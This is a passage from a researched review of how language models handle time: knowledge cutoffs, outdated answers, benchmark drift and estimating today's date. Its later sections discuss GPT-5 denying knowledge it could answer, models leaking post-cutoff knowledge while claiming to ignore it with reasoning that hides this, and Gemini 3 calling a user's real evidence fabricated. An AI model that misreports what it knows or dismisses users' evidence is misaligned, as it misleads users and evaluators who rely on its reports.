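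The team got slightly further, to 27.9, by training the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no date in the wording. They chose questions that Llama 2 could sometimes answer correctly for 2022, so the training mostly taught it which of its existing answers to give. Its score against the best-fitting year barely moved, which supports that reading. So does a control in which they trained it on answers from random years, which did not pull it towards the present. (Other studies find a similar lag. When *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* asked for the "most recent" instance of recurring events, base models gave a real but older answer to 81 per cent of prompts and the current one to 4 per cent.)

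One of Zhao's variants bears directly on honesty because users would learn how old an answer was. The researchers trained Llama 2 to use the latest year for which it seemed to have an answer and to begin with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by that year. This version scored 25.7 for 2022, a little below the best score.

A model may give an outdated answer because it lacks the newer fact, or because it has the newer fact but still favors the older one. A wrong reply alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. To distinguish them, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 handovers of positions from Wikidata, an open database of facts. The positions included heads of state and government, company chiefs, chairpersons and sports coaches. They asked four small open models about each post twice, once without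 a date and once as of a date in the newer holder's term. They looked for cases where a model favored the older name when the question had no date and the newer name when it had one.

Under the plain question, the models favoured the older holder in 53 to 54 per cent of all handovers, but that includes many that a model had never properly learned. When the researchers kept only handovers where the dated question made the newer name reasonably probable, the reversal appeared in 4 to 10 per cent of them, depending on the model. For heads of state it was 7 to 24 per cent. Losing to an older fact therefore causes some outdated answers, but only a minority in these models. In the cases they identified, a simple date prefix produced the newer name 61 to 81 per cent of the time. That range is a poor guide to how often a date would help with an arbitrary question, because the researchers had selected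 these cases for responding to a dated wording.

Hossain and colleagues tested the repetition explanation only indirectly, by comparing models. The explanation fits the evidence well, but a firm test would require counting how often each name occurs in the training data and checking whether the counts predict which name the model gives.

### Right answers with wrong dates

A model that gives the current name may still be wrong about when that person took office. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*. They start with a temporal database, in which every row has a start and an end date. They look for combinations of columns that determine a single answer at any one time, such as a country and an office, which together determine a name. Software then writes a database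 query with a condition on the dates, and a language model turns the query into an ordinary question. Because the query specifies which dates matter, the test can check the dates in a model's explanation as well as its answer.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and told them to state the dates they relied on. On questions about the present drawn from Wikipedia data, the models averaged 56.9 per cent correct. When the dates also had to be right, the average fell to 35.2 per cent. One model correctly named the King of Sweden but gave a false date for the start of his reign. On same-sex marriage laws, the average fell from 83.5 per cent to 40.7. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o led when only answers counted, with 73.9 per cent to Llama's 64.6, but Llama led when dates counted too, with 56.7 to 48.8. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the percentages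 matter less than the finding that a model can answer correctly and still get the dates wrong.

A model can qualify an answer that may be outdated by saying, for example, "A took office in January 2025 and was still there when my information ends." This sounds careful, and the start date helps the user judge how likely a change is. But if the date is wrong, it misleads the user about that likelihood, and a test that checks only the name would still mark the reply correct.

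### Time inside the model

If a date in the question can change the model's answer, something inside the model must register the date. Hossain and colleagues looked for it using *activation patching*. They ran the dated question, recorded the model's internal state at one layer (a stage of its calculation), and inserted that state while the model processed the same question without the date. At the most effective layer, which was in the upper part of each network, this switched the answer from the older name to the newer one in 72 to 85 per cent of the cases.

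They also tried *steering*, which means adding a fixed quantity to the model's internal state. They averaged the change that a date produced in that state across many questions, then added this average while the model answered undated ones. The model gave the newer name in 29 to 62 per cent of cases, compared with 18 to 31 per cent for a random change of the same size. So the shift has a partly consistent direction, but even a random change sometimes switches the answer when two names are close competitors. Writing the date in the prompt worked better than steering. A detector designed to identify questions with this conflict from the internal state performed close to chance.

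In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) used transcoders to look for features related to time. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that breaks part of a model's calculation into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found some features that respond to years in general and others that respond to a particular year. Some of these year-specific features respond to things associated with a period, such as the language of the coronavirus pandemic or the names of its public figures.

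Suppressing 31 of the general year features largely removed the effect of putting a year in the question. For 2020, the score on dated questions fell from 0.91 to 0.38 (1 is perfect), while suppressing 31 random features left it at 0.74. The model often gave a name that was neither the correct answer for that year nor its undated answer. Strengthening the features for a chosen year worked less well. On questions without a date, it raised the score for 2020 from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 when the year was written into the question. These features seem to be necessary for using a date, but strengthening them can't yet reliably make a model answer for a chosen year. The results come from small models because transcoders were not available for large ones.

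Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state indicates that a fact has changed since the cutoff, which is closer to what a user needs to know. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models and tested it on facts it had not seen. It separated changed from unchanged facts with scores of 0.80 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. Methods based on a model's confidence, or on internal signs that an answer is true, scored 0.49 to 0.56.

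A model can't contain news from after its training text ends, so the classifier is probably picking up signs that a fact was about to change or belongs to a kind that often changes. When only a fifth of the answers could be checked, the classifier found 63 per cent of the outdated facts, compared with 49 per cent for a simple estimate based on past turnover. Models may therefore contain useful information about which of their facts are at risk of going out of date. Their ordinary confidence doesn't reflect this information, so a firm answer gives users almost no evidence that a fact is still true.

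### When the answer key is out of date

Tests of factual accuracy also become outdated. Pletenev and colleagues found that some reference answers in well-known test sets have expired. This can distort comparisons between an up-to-date model and an outdated one. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on five popular test sets. They selected the questions whose answers can change, used software to search the web for the answers as of July 2025, and compared these with the official answer keys and the replies of eight models.

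Their two main measures are simple proportions. For each of $N$ changeable questions, let $k_i$ be the answer in the key, $w_i$ the answer in the world now, and $m_i$ the model's answer. The *Dataset Drift Score* is the share of keys that have expired:

$$\mathrm{DDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[k_i \neq w_i].$$

The *Evaluation Misleading Rate* is the share of questions on which the model is right about the world and loses the mark:

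$$\mathrm{EMR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[m_i = w_i \text{ and } m_i \neq k_i].$$

| Test set | Released | Drift score (%) | Misleading rate, lowest to highest of eight models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1 | 9.2–19.9 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8 | 7.6–17.1 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2 | 9.5–24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9 | 8.1–23.1 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3 | 10.5–22.5 |

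All the percentages refer to changeable questions only, so the effect on a model's total score is smaller. SelfAware's answer key still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers "India" loses the mark. If the key had outdated answers to 28 of 100 changeable questions, a model with perfect current knowledge would score 72 and a model that reproduced the key would score 100, so a developer choosing between them by score would pick the outdated model.

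The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. In a manual check, the search software's answers matched the evidence it had found about 90 per cent of the time, so some of the apparent drift is error. The BoolQ result looks especially high, because its questions have yes-or-no answers and most of the changeable ones would need to have flipped. GPT-4o-mini's results also look odd. It has the highest misleading rate on four of the five sets, and on Natural Questions that rate almost equals the drift score, as if the model had given the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated answer key. That is hard to believe of a model released a year before the search. Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to extract the current answers from the search results, so what it learned in training may have influenced the answers it was judged against.

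BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and many of the passages are as old as the answer key. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the key. With the passage, they matched the key 12.2 points more often than they matched current facts. Relying on the passage is correct on a reading test, and the same behavior makes fresh search results useful to a model. But it also leads the model to repeat outdated facts from old documents as if they were current.

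## How well models know where their knowledge ends

The reply "A was prime minister in June 2025, when my information ends" helps a user only if June 2025 is the right date. At least four dates could go in that sentence, and for most models they differ.

The *stated cutoff* is the training cutoff that a developer publishes. A model's *self-reported cutoff* is the date it gives when a user asks. Its *effective cutoff* is the date up to which it can actually answer questions, which only testing can find. A tester can also ask about later and later facts to find when the model stops claiming to know and mostly answers that it doesn't.

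Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared all four dates using American financial facts:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Effective cutoff | Claims to know stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | July 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
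| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

GPT-5's dates nearly coincide, while Llama's are spread over two and a half years.

### Why the dates disagree

A model has no record of its own training. People wrote nearly all of its training text before the model existed, so this text can't state the model's cutoff. The model has to learn the date from later training or read it in its prompt. In a reply in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, OpenAI confirms that it adds a sentence about the cutoff to GPT-4o mini's instructions. OpenAI explains that without this sentence, the model doesn't know the limit of its knowledge and makes more mistakes about the past year.

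Many of the cutoff dates that models report for themselves are far too early. When Pęzik and colleagues asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for its cutoff, it gave September 2021, almost three years before its stated cutoff of July 2024. ChatGPT's standard warning in 2023 gave the same month, so the newer model may have learned the date from copies of that warning, though that is a guess.

The stated cutoff is the date a model's training data ends, but the model may not learn what that data barely mentions, such as an appointment made in the final months. Anthropic also publishes an earlier date that allows for this. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it is February 2025, five months before the training data ends.

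Even the more cautious date can be too late. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave models only a date and asked 20 times for the market outcome that followed. The effective cutoff was the last month for which a model still recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its attempts. Haiku's was October 2024. Of the seven models with an official date to compare, five fell short of it by between three and eight months, one matched it and one ran a month past it. (For Anthropic's models Jia used the cautious date.)

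After learning from the main text collection, a chat model trains on sample replies and on people's preferences between replies. This material can be newer, so the model may know about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a stated cutoff may cover only the main collection. They asked GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two met in San Francisco on 15 November. Paleka and colleagues don't treat this as proof of newer data, because the press was already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

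### Old pages in new collections

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and found another reason why it can fall years before the stated one. They collected 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured how well various models predicted each month's versions. If $p_m$ is a model's average perplexity on the versions from month $m$, with the most extreme articles left out, the rescaled score is

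$$r_m = \frac{p_m - \min_j p_j}{\max_j p_j - \min_j p_j}.$$

The model predicts the wording of the month that scores 0 best, and Cheng and colleagues treat that month as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is often broad, so the cutoff is better read as a range.

Pythia, an open model whose training data included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, best predicted Wikipedia as it stood in that month. RedPajama, another open model, was trained on a copy from March 2023 but best predicted Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019.

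Both models' training data is public, so the researchers could search it for an explanation. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came through Common Crawl, a web archive that most developers use, because a crawl made in 2023 also collects pages that haven't been updated since 2016. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it misses many copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The Falcon web collection excluded Wikipedia's own site, but a model trained on the collection still best matched Wikipedia from around January 2020 because of copies elsewhere on the web.

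A model can therefore have different effective cutoffs for different sources. Cheng and colleagues imagine someone who asks a model with a 2023 cutoff for tax advice and gets the 2022 tax code. A single date for when "my information ends" can't account for these differences between sources.

The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which sellers of commercial models often withhold. It also measures familiarity with wording, so a model that assigns the highest probability to the 2019 version of an article may still correctly name the winner of a 2022 election. Researchers still use the method for open models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* applied it to five that Cheng and colleagues had not covered.

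### Breaks in answers about the news

LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, needs only a model's replies. It has 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, with answers that were hard to guess in advance. One question is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel in December 2024. The prompt includes instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" where that applies. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 2 against a reference answer.

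With the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in order of event date, an algorithm looks for *changepoints*, places where the average score shifts abruptly. It chooses the number of changepoints $k$ and their positions $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$ to minimise

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} C(s_{\tau_j+1}, \dots, s_{\tau_{j+1}}) + \beta k, \qquad \tau_0 = 0,\ \tau_{k+1} = n.$$

The cost $C$ is high when a single average fits a stretch of scores badly. The penalty $\beta$ for each extra changepoint keeps the algorithm from adding one every time a week's scores are low by chance.

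xAI's Grok 4 averaged 1.67 on events up to November 2024, its stated cutoff. After that, its scores dropped and its refusals rose from 6.5 to 77 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell at two changepoints, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early, partial drop like Claude's marks the end of one training stage. That explanation is doubtful for Claude's drop in February 2023, because about a dozen models from eight other developers also have a changepoint that month, and they are unlikely to have all finished a training stage at the same time. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text available to all developers, seems more likely.

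Refusal rates after the last changepoint ranged from 13 per cent for Google's small Gemma 3 4B model to 99 per cent for its Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma therefore attempted about seven in eight questions on events it had little chance of knowing about, despite the instruction not to speculate. A high refusal rate is safer for users but harder to interpret, because the test can't distinguish trained refusals from ignorance. If a developer has trained a model to decline questions about anything after a declared date, the test may place the effective cutoff too early.

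The scoring model also sometimes gives high marks to wrong answers that are reasonable guesses from old information. If asked when the boxer George Foreman died, for example, a model with an older cutoff may reply that he is still alive as of 2025, though he died on 21 March that year. Such scoring errors seem to be rare. In a check on one Polish model, only 20 of 252 answers about events after its cutoff received full marks, and some of those may have been lucky guesses.

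### Knowing and claiming to know

FinDendro, the benchmark behind the table of four dates, tests whether what a model claims to know matches what it can answer. Qian and colleagues assembled 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They scored answers against the first published figures because agencies later revise many of them.

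Each fact appears in three tasks. In the simplest, the model picks the value from a short list. For American inflation in June 2023, the choices were 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 per cent, and the answer was 3.0. The second task lists each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, so a single choice shows both the model's answer and whether it claims to know it. One version of this task asks the model to recall the value, and the other asks it to predict the value. The third task uses the prediction wording but also tells the model to answer as if it were the end of the previous month.

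A model could score well on such questions without remembering anything. Repeating last month's figure would give the right choice for 47 per cent of the numerical facts, so the researchers left those facts out when measuring knowledge. The interest rate stayed unchanged in 78 per cent of months, so they averaged accuracy over rises, cuts and unchanged months with equal weight. Always answering "unchanged" would then score only a third. After these controls, 1,340 facts remained, and guessing would get about 27 per cent right.

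| Model | Correct (%) | Claims to know (%) | Correct where it claims to know (%) | Correct where it denies knowing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 48 | 58 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 | 69 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 71 | 38 | 31 |

The claims come from the recall wording and cover all 2,226 facts, while the accuracy figures cover only the controlled facts, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. The pattern is still clear, with GPT-5 claiming to know half as much as it could answer and the two small Qwen models claiming to know about twice as much as they could answer.

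GPT-5's denials were most misleading for facts from before its effective cutoff. It denied knowing 46 per cent of them but still picked the right value for three quarters of those. For facts from after the cutoff, it denied knowing any of them, and its accuracy fell to 33 per cent. The mismatch was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 picked the right value 59 per cent of the time but claimed to know only 5 per cent. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly guessed 55.51 dollars.

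By contrast, Llama claimed to know figures up to early 2023, although its accuracy fell to chance for those after the middle of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that the same model did well on news questions up to February 2023 and tolerably up to September. Jia found that the recall of a close relative, Llama 3.1 70B, lasted up to its stated cutoff. These results are compatible if the model learned major events from its later data but few monthly statistics. They also mean that Llama has no single effective cutoff. The estimate also depends on the threshold. Under a looser rule than the one Qian and colleagues chose, the lag between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grows from one quarter to six.

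### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Researchers often test a model's forecasting by asking about past events and telling it to answer as of an earlier date. In FinDendro's last task, this instruction cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy barely moved, from 76 to 75 per cent. Llama's claims fell from 63 per cent to zero with no change in accuracy. DeepSeek's claims rose slightly, again with almost no effect on its answers. Anyone who took GPT-5's answers for forecasts would have credited it with 82 per cent accuracy on events before its effective cutoff, compared with 39 per cent on later ones.

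Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found similar leakage in answers given as probabilities. They put 477 questions from forecasting tournaments to nine models and told the models to ignore anything they knew about events after 1 January 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and the others after all of the cutoffs. A model that could follow the instruction should have done about equally well on both groups, but the instruction closed 48 per cent of the difference. It closed 91 per cent for business questions and 33 per cent for politics, perhaps because famous events are harder to ignore.

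Asking models to write out their reasoning had little further effect. Models trained to reason left later events out of their text 98.8 per cent of the time, but their remaining advantage was larger than that of other models. So a reader can't tell from the reasoning whether the answer drew on later knowledge.

The later questions may simply have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions dated to the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better, as we would expect from leakage. But Qian and colleagues found that DeepSeek's financial knowledge ended in the third quarter of that year, so the cutoff this check relies on is disputed.

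Better prompts can help a model keep to an imposed cutoff. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested cutoffs set by prompts on facts, word meanings and counterfactual questions, and found the method promising but limited. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, then had the model restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their years before answering. They asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with imposed cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event, so the right answer was "no". The extra steps raised the success rate from 72 to 89.5 per cent. A general instruction to think step by step, however, lowered GPT-4o's success rate on the counterfactual questions from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent.

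These success rates measure whether the model gives the answer that fits the imposed date. Even when a model gives that answer, later knowledge could still shape the probabilities it assigns, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Naming a past date may even lead the model to use that knowledge. Jia gave models old economic data with the dates removed, then added back only the date. All six 2026 models tested became relatively more pessimistic about months now famous for crises.

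### The wrong cutoff in GPT-5.4's prompt

If a model doesn't know its own training cutoff, developers can try putting the date in its prompt, but this only helps if the date is right. OpenAI places its own text ahead of a business's instructions. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, showed that GPT-5 could give the current date even when his instructions didn't mention it. A developer's complaint, *TO OPENAI*, reproduces the hidden text, including the line "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-10". GPT-5 also gave Qian and colleagues October 2024 as its cutoff. Its stated cutoff is September 2024, so it was probably repeating the prompt.

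GPT-5.4's prompt contained a far larger error. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active in April 2026, the user dmarkin reported that the model gave June 2024 as its cutoff and cited its system prompt. OpenAI's documentation and the University of Florida's page on the model both give 31 August 2025, 14 months later. The model also declined to "state reliably" facts from after June 2024, but another user got news from it up to June 2025 without web search, so it did have later knowledge. A third user reproduced the error and promised to raise it with the team.

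In the prime minister example, an error of that size would make a 17-month gap look like 31 months. The model would doubt A's position more than it should, and might deny knowing about an appointment that appeared many times in its training data. Placing the cutoff too late would be worse, because the model would sound sure of things it could not have learned. The gap also depends on the current date, which can be wrong too.

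A false cutoff also misleads users about which model they are using. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a customer found that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024 in one OpenAI product and August 2025 in another, and suspected the company of secretly substituting an older model. Jia lists the official date as December 2025. An outdated line in a prompt would explain these answers at least as well as a swap.

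### Is it dishonest to deny what one can answer?

GPT-5's answer about Intel could be called dishonest. It said "I do not know this value", but it picked 55.51 dollars both when asked to recall the shares' closing price and when asked to predict it as of December 2020. If a model believes whatever it answers consistently under different wordings, then GPT-5 believed that figure and misreported its belief. Ordinary training could produce this unintentionally. If developers reward a model for declining questions about anything after a certain date, it can learn to decline while still retaining the fact.

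Alternatively, the model may have been wrong about what it knew. "I don't know" is a claim about one's own reliability, and people make sincere mistakes about that too. Someone who picks the right price from a list of four may honestly deny knowing it, since recognising a figure is easier than producing it. GPT-5's claims were still informative. It was right far more often where it claimed to know, and it stopped claiming to know in the same quarter that its knowledge ended. It very rarely claimed to know share prices, which is what one would expect if it had learned from human writing that hardly anyone remembers them.

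A direct test would ask for a probability along with the denial. If GPT-5 gave 55.51 a 75 per cent chance while denying that it knew the price, its estimate would be sound and its wording misleading. If it gave 30 per cent, it would be underestimating itself. FinDendro allowed only "know" and "don't know", so it can't settle the matter. (Training that gives credit for abstaining could encourage either fault.)

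On present evidence, poor self-knowledge explains more of these denials than concealment does. GPT-4o named the date of the Biden–Xi meeting once its prompt gave a later cutoff, which suggests that its earlier denial came from a mistaken premise about itself. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 a similar mistaken premise about itself, and it was reasonable for the model to rely on it. The user still got a false impression, but OpenAI was responsible for that and could correct it by changing one line.

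If a user tells a model to pretend that today is 31 May 2023 and the model therefore denies knowing about later events, it doesn't deceive anyone who knows about the instruction. The harm begins when someone publishes the model's answers as forecasts.

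## How a model can judge today's date

A model needs both today's date and its training cutoff to work out how old its information is. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), a trained model can't read a computer's system time. If the context doesn't supply the date, the model can only produce one that looks plausible given its training text, usually one near the end of the period that text covers.

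Software often supplies the date. Many open models come with a chat template, code that arranges instructions and messages into the text the model receives, and some templates add a date automatically. That date can be wrong or missing. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines the templates of six open models. Five take the date from the host computer's clock, but Llama 3.1's inserts 26 July 2024 unless someone passes it a different one. If a business ran Llama 3.1 in November 2026 without setting the date, the date in the prompt would make the model's information seem seven months old when it was nearly three years old. The templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral Small put the date in a default system prompt, so it disappears when a developer writes their own.

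### Two measures of the current year

A model may not use the correct date consistently, even when the date is in its context. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present.

The tense measure uses unfinished sentences such as "In 1960 there". A model that treats 1960 as past should continue with "was" or "were", and one that treats it as present or future should continue with "is", "are" or "will". The researchers varied the year and took the first one for which the past forms were less likely than the others:

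$$y^* = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

They tried this on 13 base models, which haven't yet been trained as chat assistants. The estimates differed from the training cutoffs by ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia method of Cheng and colleagues. A version of the tense sentence that also named a month gave January 2023 for RedPajama, whose cutoff is June 2023. But this version can be badly wrong. It gave January 2029 for OLMo 2 7B, whose training text ends in December 2023.

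The direct measure asks for the year in ten different ways, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averages the answers.

A model acquires these two senses of the year at different points in its training. OLMo 2 first learns from a large web collection, then from a smaller, higher-quality one. When training moved to the second collection, the tense-implied year of the 1B version rose from 2021 to 2023. A simple count of which tenses appear with which years in the text shifted in the same direction, with the switch from past to present falling at 2017 in the first collection and 2023 in the second. Later training as a chat assistant hardly changed the model's tense-implied year.

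Before that later training, the base model's answers varied widely between prompts, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After it had trained on sample replies, it answered 2023 to every prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues then altered the samples to find out why. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave one consistent year, 2021. Adding 200 to every year in the samples made it answer 2223. So learning to answer questions made the model settle on a single year, and the years in the sample replies determined which one.

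The two measures also seem to depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers could switch the predicted tense by changing a single direction in the model's internal state as it read the year. They found no equivalent for the stated year, because the parts of the network that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

### Telling a model what year it is

Van Adrichem and colleagues next tried to shift both senses of the year in OLMo 2 1B to a new target year. They put that year in the system prompt, trained the model on sample replies with shifted years, and edited its weights directly to add a new association.

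| Change | Year the model states | Year its verb tenses imply |
|---|---|---|
| Target year in the system prompt | Correct for 94.6% of 351 targets | Correct for 1.7% |
| Training on replies with shifted years | Within a year of all 8 targets | Correct for 1 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | Correct for all 8 | Wrong by at least 5 years for all 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | Stays at 2022 or 2023 | Within 6 years of all 8 |

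The 94.6 per cent comes from a version trained with a system prompt that named the year. Without that training, the model stated the target year about half the time.

The 1.7 per cent success rate understates how well the prompt works in ordinary use. The targets ran from 1900 to 2250, but the year implied by the model's tenses always stayed between 2019 and 2030. All of the roughly six successes must therefore be among the 12 targets in that range, where the success rate is about half. A developer whose model is two or three years out of date is working within that range. Some of the successes may be coincidences, though, since the model's tenses implied the early 2020s anyway.

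Newer and larger models didn't reliably do better. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the target year every time, but Qwen3.5-27B shifted its tenses to match for 53 per cent of targets and Qwen3.5-9B for only 1 per cent.

Correctly answering "What year is it?" is therefore weak evidence that a model will reason from that year. In the running example, a model could repeat from its prompt that today is 30 November 2026 and still describe an election due in early 2026 as upcoming. The Stanford experiments don't show how often this happens, because the choice between "was" and "is" may be a habit of language, like writing last year's date in January, that has little effect on reasoning about facts. A more informative test would make the model use the date, for example by asking which scheduled elections have taken place since its cutoff.

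A developer could also instruct the model to write out how old its information is before it answers: "My information ends in June 2025 and today is 30 November 2026, so it is 17 months old." The calculated age is then in the context, where it can influence the rest of the answer. Nobody in these studies tested that exact instruction, but Asai and colleagues got models to respect an imposed cutoff more often by having them restate it first.

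### Estimating the date without a clock

If the context contains no date, the model can still estimate one. Its developer needed some time to finish and release it, and people have then been using it for some further time. Suppose that release typically comes 8 months after the training cutoff and that people use a model evenly over the next 18 months, so that a question arrives on average 9 months after release. With $c$ for the cutoff, $r$ for the release and $n$ for the present,

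$$E[n - c] = E[r - c] + E[n - r] = 8 + 9 = 17 \text{ months}.$$

A model with a cutoff of 30 June 2025 should therefore guess that it is about the end of November 2026.

Developers' published dates suggest that the delay between training cutoff and release varies widely. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google launched nearly ten months later, on 18 November 2025 (Reid, 2025, *Google Search with Gemini 3*). Mistral Small 3 came out in January 2025, and its template gives its knowledge cutoff as 1 October 2023, almost 16 months earlier. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the delay was only about two months. Eight months is a reasonable middle value, but a model that assumes it could easily be wrong by half a year.

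The nine-month estimate for time in service is more of a guess. Use probably peaks soon after release, which would lower the average, but some models stay in use for a long time. GPT-4o's gap had reached 29 months by early 2026, according to tianpan.co.

The model should give a range with its estimate. Under the simple assumptions above, today is equally likely to be any day from the end of February 2026 to the end of August 2027. Ten of those 18 months fall in 2026 and eight in 2027, so the model should assign a probability of 56 per cent to 2026 and 44 per cent to 2027. The cutoff year, 2025, gets no probability. A shorter release delay would give it some, but 2025 would still be a poor guess. A model that always answered "June 2025" would be wrong by 17 months on average, compared with 4.5 months for one that always answered "November 2026".

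Some models decline to guess the date. Tanaikech (2025), in *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, recorded a reply in which Gemini said that it didn't know the date and could only give its knowledge cutoff or state its inability to know. This is honest about the lack of a clock, but it withholds a useful estimate, and the model can still rely on a date in other answers. To give the age of someone born in 1990, it has to subtract from some year, and if it hasn't estimated the current year, it will probably use one from its training. It also relies on a date when it decides how firmly to name A as prime minister, and an estimated gap of 17 months gives it a reason to hedge even though it doesn't know the exact date.

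A better reply would be, "It's probably 2026, or possibly 2027. I can't see a clock, so please tell me the date if it matters." If the user then asks for a single year, the model should say 2026. For a contract or a medical record, it should ask for the date or leave a blank, because even a good estimate will probably get the day wrong.

Clues in the conversation can improve the estimate. A genuine document dated 1 December 2026 rules out every earlier date. Under the same assumptions, that leaves a nine-month range with a midpoint in mid-April 2027. The true date is probably earlier than that, since people tend to paste in recent documents. The estimate also depends on the model's estimate of its own cutoff, which is often too early and would make the estimated date too early.

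### Gemini 3's disbelief about 2025

An estimate like this would have helped in November 2025, when Gemini 3 rejected Andrej Karpathy's statement that it was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces his account. When he gave the model articles and images from 2025, it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It called real Wikipedia entries fakes and cited small details in the thumbnails of Google Image results as "dead giveaways". Karpathy later realised that he hadn't switched on the search tool. He also suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, which may have contributed to the mistake.

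With search on, the model confirmed the date and the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the game Grand Theft Auto VI. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, it then wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." The model has no internal clock, and a more accurate explanation is that it had assigned almost no probability to the year being 2025.

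If a model starts out almost certain that it is not 2025, even good evidence will look like a trick. Suppose it gives 2025 one chance in a thousand, and the articles are 50 times as likely to appear if it really is 2025 as if someone is fooling the model. After reading them, the model should still give 2025 only about a 5 per cent chance. If it had started at 90 per cent, the same articles would take it to 99.8 per cent. Further articles from the same user add little, because a user who forged the first ones could forge more. Search results are harder for a user to fake, which may be why they changed the model's answer.

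The date Karpathy gave should not have been surprising. It fell nearly ten months after the model's training cutoff and one day before its release. The public could not have used the model much earlier, so November 2025 was more plausible than any date in 2024.

Supplying the right date didn't solve the problem for other users. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue when its system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In examples quoted in the same post, the summary of its reasoning described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", but the reply contained only the edits she had asked for. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that this earlier model had a similar problem and attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock.

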